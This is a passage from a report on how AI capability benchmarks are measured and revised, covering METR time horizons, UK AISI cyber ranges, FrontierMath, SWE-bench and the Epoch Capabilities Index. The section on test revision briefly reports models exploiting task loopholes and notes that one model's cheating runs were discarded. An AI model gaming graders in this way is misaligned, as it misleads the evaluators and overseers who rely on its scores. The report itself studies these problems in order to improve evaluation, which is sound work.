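| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
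| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these results lie within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Most of the changes METR tested lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so its published value for Opus 4.6 is probably too high, unless an error in the opposite direction offsets this.

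### Models near the end of the suite

Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the limit of what the suite could measure. An evaluator needs tasks that a model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Version 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of where a very strong model starts to fail.

Suppose a suite's longest tasks are twenty 16-hour tasks, and an evaluator applies METR's formula to these alone with a slope of 0.6. A model that solves 12 of them has a horizon of about 31 hours, while solving two more roughly doubles the horizon to about 66 hours. If the suite also had tasks of 60 or 100 hours, the results on those tasks would show which figure was closer to the truth.

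The model's successes on shorter tasks set a fairly firm lower limit. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so lopsided, with a lower end less than half the estimate and an upper end more than five times the estimate. Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved faster than METR could add tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

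UK AISI had the same problem with its own time horizons for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once the institute lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. It kept the limit, while acknowledging that this understates what the models can do.

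### The dispute over human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's data on human completion times is too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin counts roughly three successful attempts per task in the original suite, many of them by the same people. METR paid the baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. It offered a bonus for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task.

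Witkin also objects that the baseliners lacked the knowledge people have in their own jobs. METR had found that engineers who maintained its code solved problems from that code 5 to 18 times faster than baseliners did. So a task that METR rates at five hours might take a suitable engineer only one hour.

METR accepts much of this last point. It says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, and that a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. On the problems from METR's code, AI systems did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A horizon of 12 hours therefore compares a model with capable newcomers, and overstates what the model could take over from someone who knows the job.

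Other flaws make the human times too short. METR discards failed attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%, a change about as large as many of the reductions METR found in March.

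METR's estimated times have problems too. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor describes having to recruit a tester for a task they wrote for METR. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest, but worries about others with the same incentive. METR's data also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

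Witkin is right that the confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times. He expects this uncertainty to be enormous, but when ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals for models' horizons became only 14% wider. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel out, which may explain the small effect, but an error shared across tasks would not. If METR's baseliners were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

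An error that multiplied all horizons by the same amount would leave the rate of progress unchanged. Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the true rate of progress would be slower than METR's estimate. So far the checks support METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the HCAST contributor found that leaving out all tasks with estimated times barely changed the trend.

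However, these checks cannot rule out Witkin's explanation. ErnestScribbler had no data on whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a consistent error in the estimated times could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025.

METR's claims are more cautious than those of many people who use its chart. One of the paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, said that they were most confident that an exponential trend exists on their tasks. They were less confident of the precise doubling time, less confident still of any exact horizon, and least confident that the results carry over to real software work. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a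 computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can mark them, and they involve no other people and little prior knowledge. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for "messiness", or features of real work such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even when those were no longer than the tidier ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

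### Ten attempts at one network

METR has more than 200 tasks, so bad luck on one of them matters little for most models. Other tests consist of a single large task that evaluators can run only a few times. One is The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by UK AISI. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. UK AISI estimates this would take a human 20 hours. No defenders try to stop the model, and it can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

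In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

The success rate doubled, but chance could easily have produced the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about a 37% probability of a split at least as uneven as three and six (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they treat a difference as established. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten attempts to meet that threshold. With 30 attempts each and the same success rates, p would be about 0.04.

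Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of each checkpoint's success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and from about 26% to 88% for six.

The newer checkpoint may well still be better. It also completed the institute's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint never completed it. This result alone is weak evidence, because even if the earlier checkpoint had failed ten attempts, p would be about 0.21. But it also favors the newer checkpoint, and UK AISI describes that checkpoint's cyber results as stronger in general. Epoch AI likewise distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from a much stronger April 2026 version. Epoch AI suggests that some people had underrated Mythos Preview because they were looking at results from the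 early version.

Counting completed steps gives more information about each attempt than recording a pass or fail, because an attempt that fails at step 31 scores higher than one that fails at step 3. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But the steps are not independent. If a model gets stuck at step 10, the later steps go untested, so ten attempts at 32 steps are much closer to ten observations than to 320.

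More attempts would show which checkpoint is better at The Last Ones, but even a thousand would reveal little about how either performs on other networks. Finding that out would require tests on more networks. UK AISI had only two networks in May 2026, so it did not use them to estimate time horizons.

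## How results lead to a revised test

METR and UK AISI both ran short of long tasks in 2026, a problem evaluators could address by writing more. A round of results can also reveal that some tasks are broken, that models may have seen the answers in training, or that a model may have found a way to pass a task without solving it. Evaluators then audit the tasks, repair or drop the bad ones, add and check new ones, and publish a new edition. If they choose what to change by looking only at which models failed, the new scores can be less accurate than the old ones.

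### What the results can reveal

METR released version 1.1 of its task suite on 29 January 2026. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote that colleagues might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. Agents had already written imperfect versions of a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

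Whether a suite is saturated depends on the success rate required. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, answers people who thought Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart by arguing that it did so only at the 50% level, and that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. He has a point at 80%. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off the chart as four hours, and version 1.1 of METR's suite has 31 tasks at least twice that long.

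At a 95% success rate, faulty tasks become the main problem, as they do for the 99% horizons that METR declines to report. To measure high reliability, an evaluator needs fewer long tasks and many more tasks without faults.

A task's checker may reject a correct solution, for instance because a hidden test looks for a function name that isn't in the instructions, or it may accept a bad solution because it checks too little. METR published a note on the second problem in March 2026. According to its title, many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, would not be merged into the software they were meant to fix.

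Contamination can affect even a well-designed task. Rewording the instructions or fixing the checker doesn't remove the answer from what a model has learned, so the evaluator has to replace the task, and preferably keep the new one private.

The remaining problem is a loophole that lets a model pass without doing the work. An evaluator can discard the suspicious runs but may lose the most useful data. When METR (2026) left out the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no results for several informative long tasks. Closing the loophole before the next round is better, though a stronger model may find another.

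### How METR revised its suite

An audit starts with the task and the transcripts of models attempting it. The auditor has to decide whether a failure was caused by the model and whether a success was real. Small flaws in the task can be repaired. If the repair would turn it into a different task, or take more effort than the task is worth, it makes more sense to drop the task.

For version 1.1, METR mostly changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, were easy to exploit, or had errors in their scoring. The whole revision looked like this:

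| Tasks in METR's suite | Number |
|---|---|
| Original suite | 170 |
| Removed | 15 |
| Kept, with changes | 53 |
| Kept unchanged | 102 |
| Added | 73 |
| Version 1.1 | 228 |

Fewer than half of the tasks in version 1.1 appeared in the same form in the original suite. Of the 53 changed tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 had a new estimate of how long a human takes to complete them, and 13 had both.

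Changing the estimate of how long a task takes humans affects the score even if every model performs exactly as before. Suppose METR rates a task at four hours, and strong models usually pass it. If METR then decides that the task takes eight hours, those models get longer time horizons. The correction may well be right, but the longer horizons don't reflect progress in AI.

All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, the collection that already supplied most of the suite. METR had left them out of its original paper, and they later passed its quality checks. Using existing tasks is quick, but the supply is limited, and how quickly models caught up suggests that it contained too few very hard tasks.

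METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which let it test stronger models. But the share of these tasks with measured human times fell from 43% to 16%, so METR relied much more on researchers' guesses about how long the tasks take people.

METR also acknowledged that it had updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and some older models' horizons changed by more than half. METR considered the new suite an improvement and worth the change, but the experience led it to stress the importance of defining the kinds of tasks it wants to measure. Without that definition, an evaluator can improve every task and still end up measuring something else.

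### Errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, very hard mathematics problems with exact answers that a computer can mark. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest level, now had 43 problems instead of 50.

A computer can only compare a model's answer with the one it has been given. If the mathematician who wrote the problem made a mistake, the computer will mark correct answers wrong. Few people can check problems at this level, and while models fail nearly everything, there is little reason to suspect the answer key. Errors start to matter when models become good enough to solve the problems. If all of the errors had been wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would have scored only 58%. Many may have been less serious, but even if only a fraction were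 wrong answers, they would have hidden progress near the top of the scale.

SWE-bench, which tests programming, had similar trouble. It uses real bug reports from open-source software. A model gets the code from before the bug was fixed and writes its own fix, which hidden tests then check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that human programmers screened.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

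The two findings are worse together. About 82 of the 138 problems were flawed, which is 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the other problems would score about 84%. To score higher, it would have to guess details missing from the bug report or have memorized the original fix. On these problems, a contaminated model could therefore outscore one that is better at programming.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same type, and found flaws in about 30% of the problems. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, because the 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, where one would expect many broken tests. The SWE-bench Verified audit gives no error rate for the other 362 problems.

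### How revision can bias the scores

Auditing failures first makes sense when time is short, because a task that no model passes is quite likely to be broken. But this finds only faults that make models look worse than they are. Tasks that accept bad solutions stay in the test, because nobody examines the successes.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Eighty are sound, ten have graders that reject every solution, and ten have graders that accept every solution. A model that can solve 60% of such tasks passes 48 of the sound ones, none of the ten that reject everything, and all ten that accept everything. It scores 58%, which happens to be close to 60% because the two kinds of fault almost cancel out.

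The evaluator audits the failures and repairs the ten tasks that rejected everything. The model solves six of them, which raises its score to 64%. Every repair was correct, yet the score is further from the truth than before. To get the true score of 60%, the evaluator would also have to repair the tasks that accept everything. An evaluator can avoid this problem by auditing a random sample of all runs, preferably without telling the auditors which ones passed.

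METR's revision was less one-sided than this. METR looked for tasks that were easy to exploit, where a fix tends to lower scores, and also for checkers that rejected good work, where a fix raises them.

A second bias arises when an evaluator makes a test harder by keeping only the questions that a particular model failed. Suppose models A and B each solve a random half of 100 questions. If the evaluator keeps the 50 that A failed, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores about 50%. The models are equally able, but the evaluator chose the questions based only on A's weaknesses.

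In practice the difference would usually be smaller, because models tend to struggle with the same questions. If A and B failed exactly the same ones, both would score 0%, and the comparison would at least be fair. Chance also affects the scores, because a model may fail a question once and pass it the next time.

GPT-5's uneven record on METR's roughly two-hour tasks helps illustrate how keeping only failed tasks can lower a model's score. In a hypothetical set of 90 such tasks, GPT-5 always solves 30, never solves 30, and has even odds on each of the other 30. In a single run, it would fail the 30 it never solves and about 15 of the uncertain ones. If the evaluator kept only these 45, GPT-5 would pass seven or eight of them in the next run. Its score would fall from 50% to about 17% without any change in the model.

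Selecting tasks because a model fails them also makes progress look faster than it is. The model used for filtering gets an artificially low score, so the next model's improvement over it looks larger than it is. An evaluator can reduce this bias by filtering with several unrelated models, or avoid it by choosing tasks for reasons independent of any model's failures, as METR did when it decided to add tasks that take humans longer.

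People can also introduce a selection effect by anticipating the results. METR reports from its controlled experiments that early 2025 models slowed experienced software developers down, while newer data suggests that more recent models speed them up. But METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks from the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work. This left tasks on which AI helped less, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggests. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to interpret. METR is changing the study and has explored alternatives, such as using transcripts of agents' work to estimate the time saved.

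### Replacing the pass mark with a price

Longer tasks postpone saturation, but each still has a pass mark that a model will eventually reach. METR has also tried a measure that has no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. AI is the cheaper option only below that budget. The measure counts the cost of running the AI system, the computing power for experiments, and human working time.

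METR estimated how much work went into speed gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain, partly because most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

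Six AI models then started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The six models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The competition's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable in principle, but found many of them unoriginal.

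This kind of test can distinguish a model that gains 1% from one that gains 3%, where a pass mark of 5% would fail both. But it covers a narrow subject, and its result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The records are also public, so a model trained later could have read about improvements made after the starting point. METR still kept developing the idea, and in September 2026 it used a constrained version called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

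### METR's update of November 2026

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had already named the larger aim of better understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 goes further in this direction than version 1.1 did and concentrates on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research.

Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially where a computer can check the work, even with much longer tasks in the suite. In that respect, the old finding still held after a substantial change in the test. The update uses a new scale called MCI alongside the time horizon, and it has separate appendices on estimating difficulty, checking the time horizon and modelling the MCI.

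It also includes tasks that need judgement and can't be scored automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The Opus 5.5 evaluation in September had already included a set of conceptual arguments, so METR had been working with this kind of task for at least two months.

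Judgement is worth testing separately because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can easily check the results. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or may take months to become clear. Models could therefore improve quickly on METR's older tasks while improving much less at the decisions that guide research.

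The models improved at evaluation design. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", whereas newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. The bar may be lower than real usefulness, or a design may need more work before METR would use it. Either way, a count of useful designs would miss the improvement, since that count was zero.

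Evaluators need new tasks faster than people have been able to write and time them. If METR's staff are right about the designs, AI models cannot yet take over the writing, although they can already solve most of the tasks that people wrote for them.

Human marking brings back some of the problems that automatic checkers were supposed to solve. Two researchers may disagree about a design, and their standards may rise as they see better ones. Marking is also slow, so there will be fewer results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

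### Naam's case against the chart

Naam's essay appeared on the same day as METR's update. He argues that test tasks greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real work, because evaluators need tasks that a computer can mark as a success or failure, which favours clear-cut problems. Using evidence from inside AI companies, he finds that models can handle real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. OpenAI's own figure was lower because, unlike Naam, it did not allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools.

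He compares these figures with what METR's chart seems to imply for current models. METR has not measured all of them, so forecasters extrapolate from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of his criticism is therefore aimed at forecasts based on METR's results. But METR's own measurement for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, is four hours, which is also 15 times the OpenAI figure.

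Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for newcomers to a task, while OpenAI's and Google's researchers are working on their own systems. METR found that maintainers of its own code had a 5- to 18-fold advantage. Dividing Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 by that advantage leaves a gap of roughly two to eight times, which is still large enough to matter to anyone planning to replace staff with agents.

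Different standards of success probably explain some of the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts research tasks that agents complete on their own, while a METR task ends when the solution passes a check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A program that passes its tests but needs two hours of repairs would count as a success for METR but might not for an OpenAI researcher.

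Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks increased far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of this:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we assume every task in a group has the group's middle length, about 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same period.

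This estimate is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests how Naam and METR could both be right about the rate of progress. Agents at OpenAI became much more likely to finish long tasks, at a pace not far from METR's trend, but not much more reliable on short ones. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time would have noticed little change.

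Success rates on real work also depend on which tasks staff assign. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If staff gave agents less monitoring and more coding, the average would fall even if the models stayed the same. People tend to give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its improvement. A fixed test suite avoids this problem, which is a good reason for evaluators to keep using one alongside company data.

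METR's new tasks only partly answer Naam's criticism. He credits METR with understanding the gap and working to reduce it. METR had acknowledged, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring left little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The evaluation-design task addresses that limitation, and its results support Naam, since models did much worse when a person had to find their work useful. The speedrun gives models a budget, whereas most of the old tasks had no resource limits.

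But in all of these tasks, METR still defines the problem and gives it to the model. Lee points out that in real workplaces, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the goal can change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. A model asked to design an evaluation doesn't have to decide whether a new one is needed, as METR's staff first had to do.

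## Comparing scores after the test or its setup has changed

Suppose a model scored 60% on last year's test, and a newer model scores 50% on this year's harder test. The two scores alone don't show which model is better. The simplest way to find out is to run the older model on the new test. If nobody can run the older model any more, the evaluator can join the old and new results into one series, which assumes both tests measure on the same scale. Or the evaluator can collect scores from many tests and estimate every model's ability and every test's difficulty together.

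These comparisons become harder if the software around the model has also changed. When METR released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, it also switched from Vivaria, the evaluation software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI.

### Running old models again

METR had published time horizons for 33 models on its original suite but re-estimated only 14 of them on version 1.1. Developers had withdrawn some of the other 19. Testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the part of the harness that lets a model use tools. Others had been so far behind the leading models at release that their horizons were unlikely to change the trend. METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 shortly before OpenAI withdrew both models.

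Leaving out weaker models makes sense for a trend through the leading ones. Of the 14 models, 11 had been state of the art, compared with 17 of the original 33. But the missing models make it easier to compare scores from different versions of the suite by mistake. On the original suite, xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes and OpenAI's o3 had 94. On version 1.1, o3 has 121 minutes, and METR's January results include no new figure for Grok 4. Comparing Grok 4's old 109 minutes with o3's new 121 would wrongly suggest that o3 had been ahead. METR shows the two versions as separate series on its results page, which makes this mistake less likely.

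These are some of the models with both results:

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

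The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change a lot. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and is 1.5 times on version 1.1. The November version of GPT-4 loses nearly all its lead over the March version.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, though the one for the November GPT-4 is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the intervals show how far a horizon might move if METR replaced the whole suite, and METR kept most of the tasks.

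GPT-5's large rise is less surprising given how few tasks determined its original score. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks in the original suite that take a human between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of 2025's leading models. Changing a handful of these tasks could easily change a model's measured horizon by half.

### Why the doubling time fell

The horizons of leading models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the original suite and every 131 days on version 1.1. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the original suite and 89 days on version 1.1. Compounded over a year, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 4.6, and one of 131 days multiplies it by 6.9.

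Comparing the same two models on both versions of the suite shows how this happened. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart. On the original suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes between them, which is about 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On version 1.1, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is about 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days.

Most of the difference comes from the change in GPT-4's horizon. The doubling time would have fallen to 155 days if GPT-4's horizon alone had changed, and to 167 days if Opus 4.5's alone had changed. GPT-4's horizon fell by only 1.9 minutes while Opus 4.5's rose by 31, but doubling time depends on ratios, and GPT-4's horizon shrank by a third. An evaluator who wants a reliable growth rate therefore needs good measurements of old, weak models, which developers withdraw first.

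The software change cannot explain GPT-4's fall, because METR ran the March 2023 version on Vivaria both times. The fall must come from the tasks or from chance.

METR calculates its doubling times by fitting a line to all the leading models in each series, so they differ somewhat from the two-model figures. It gets 165 days for the original suite (95% confidence interval 129 to 211) and 131 days for version 1.1 (107 to 161). The intervals overlap, and METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend. The drop is therefore no evidence that AI progress sped up in January 2026, and anyone who quotes a doubling time should say which suite it comes from.

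A series of scores can also change without any new test runs. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by more than those of earlier models. An evaluator can correct such a mistake for every model, including withdrawn ones, by recalculating from stored results. If the correction had cut the horizon of Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the two-model doubling time would have risen from 151 days to 159, undoing more than a third of the change that came with version 1.1.

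### Joining old and new results

METR had no version 1.1 results for models released before 2023, so it could not recalculate its trend since 2019 from that version alone. Instead, it combined the original horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The doubling time changed little, from 195.8 days to 196.5.

This stability comes mostly from how METR built the series. The three earliest points are identical in both versions, so they fix one end of the trend line. GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 are nearly seven years apart, which is between 12 and 13 doublings at METR's rate. The increase in Opus 4.5's horizon adds only about a seventh of a doubling. GPT-4 is closer to the middle of the period, so the drop in its horizon lowers the line without changing its slope much.

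The new points fit a straight line slightly less well. The average rate since 2019 is the same, but the joined series grows more slowly in the earlier years and faster in the later ones. The doubling time of 196 days alone doesn't show this change.

Joining the series also hides a gap in the evidence, because METR could not run the three oldest models again. If it had, and their horizons had halved, a line from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 would have given a doubling time of about 180 days. Their horizons would probably have changed by less than that, since such weak models succeed mainly on tasks that take people a few seconds, and METR added no tasks of that kind. But this is a guess, and anyone who joins the series is treating it as a measurement.

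An evaluator can also link two editions of a test through the tasks they share. METR kept 102 tasks unchanged and could, in principle, compare old and new models on those alone. This would remove the effect of the new tasks but discard more than half of the tasks of eight hours or more.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that may never have taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test, as *AI Measurement Science* explains.

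For a model m and a benchmark b, the predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α_b, determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a narrow range of ability. METR bases difficulty on the time a human needs to complete a task, while Ho and colleagues estimate it from the models' scores alone.

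Scores from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* show how two benchmarks can share a scale. GPT-5 mini has an index value of 141.96 and scored 19% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 nano has a value of 138.81 and scored 8%. The formula gives both scores if FrontierMath has a slope of about 0.315 and a difficulty of about 146.6. GPT-5 mini also scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school competition. If that test has the same slope, its difficulty is about 137.9.

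Suppose model A has taken only OTIS Mock AIME, model B has taken only FrontierMath, and both scored 50%. A's ability is then 137.9 and B's is 146.6. The formula predicts that A would score about 6% on FrontierMath and B about 94% on OTIS Mock AIME. The comparison is possible because GPT-5 mini took both tests.

Ho and colleagues do this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 known scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the table is empty. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks for the index.

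The numbers on such a scale are partly arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort to 150, and planned to keep roughly to those values as it added benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with 150 is not "15% better" than one with 130.

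Every new score can also change the estimates for older models. When Ho and colleagues added results from before 2023, GPT-5's estimate fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62. The changes are small, but they show that an index value depends on the edition of the data, much as a time horizon depends on the task suite.

### How the index compares with time horizons

METR's horizons are not among the scores behind the index, so they provide a useful check. Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts them fairly well:

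time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58).

The fit has an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The formula gives about 3.8 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, both between METR's old and new results. But it gives only 43 minutes for Claude Opus 4, half of METR's original 86. The index follows the general trend much better than it predicts the horizon of any one model.

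Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of leading models has risen by 0.55 units a year since 2023. At that rate, their formula implies that horizons double about every 125 days, which is closer to METR's new figure of 131 than to the old 165. This only partly supports the new figure, because they fitted the formula to METR's own horizons.

They also found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, which agrees with METR's results. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The agreement between the two measures is therefore more convincing than the detection result alone.

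### When linking fails

Linking depends on models that have taken several of the tests. Suppose GPT-5 mini were the only model to have taken both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, and through bad luck it had scored 68% on OTIS Mock AIME instead of 78%. The estimated difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME would rise by 1.6 points, and so would the estimated ability of every model that had taken only that test.

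Ho and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out models tested on three or fewer benchmarks. When they required less overlap, more models received implausibly high or low estimates. The problem is worst for older models, because the data contains only a handful from 2019 to 2023. Including them lowers the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Anthropic has its own version of the index, but its scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's because few results connect the two datasets, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

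Shared models must also be neither too weak nor too strong for the tests. If they all score near zero on a new benchmark, it is hard to tell from the results how difficult the benchmark is. With the slope from the FrontierMath example, a rise in score from 1% to 2% corresponds to 2.2 index points, while a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.13. One lucky answer near the bottom of the scale can therefore look like a real difference in ability. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

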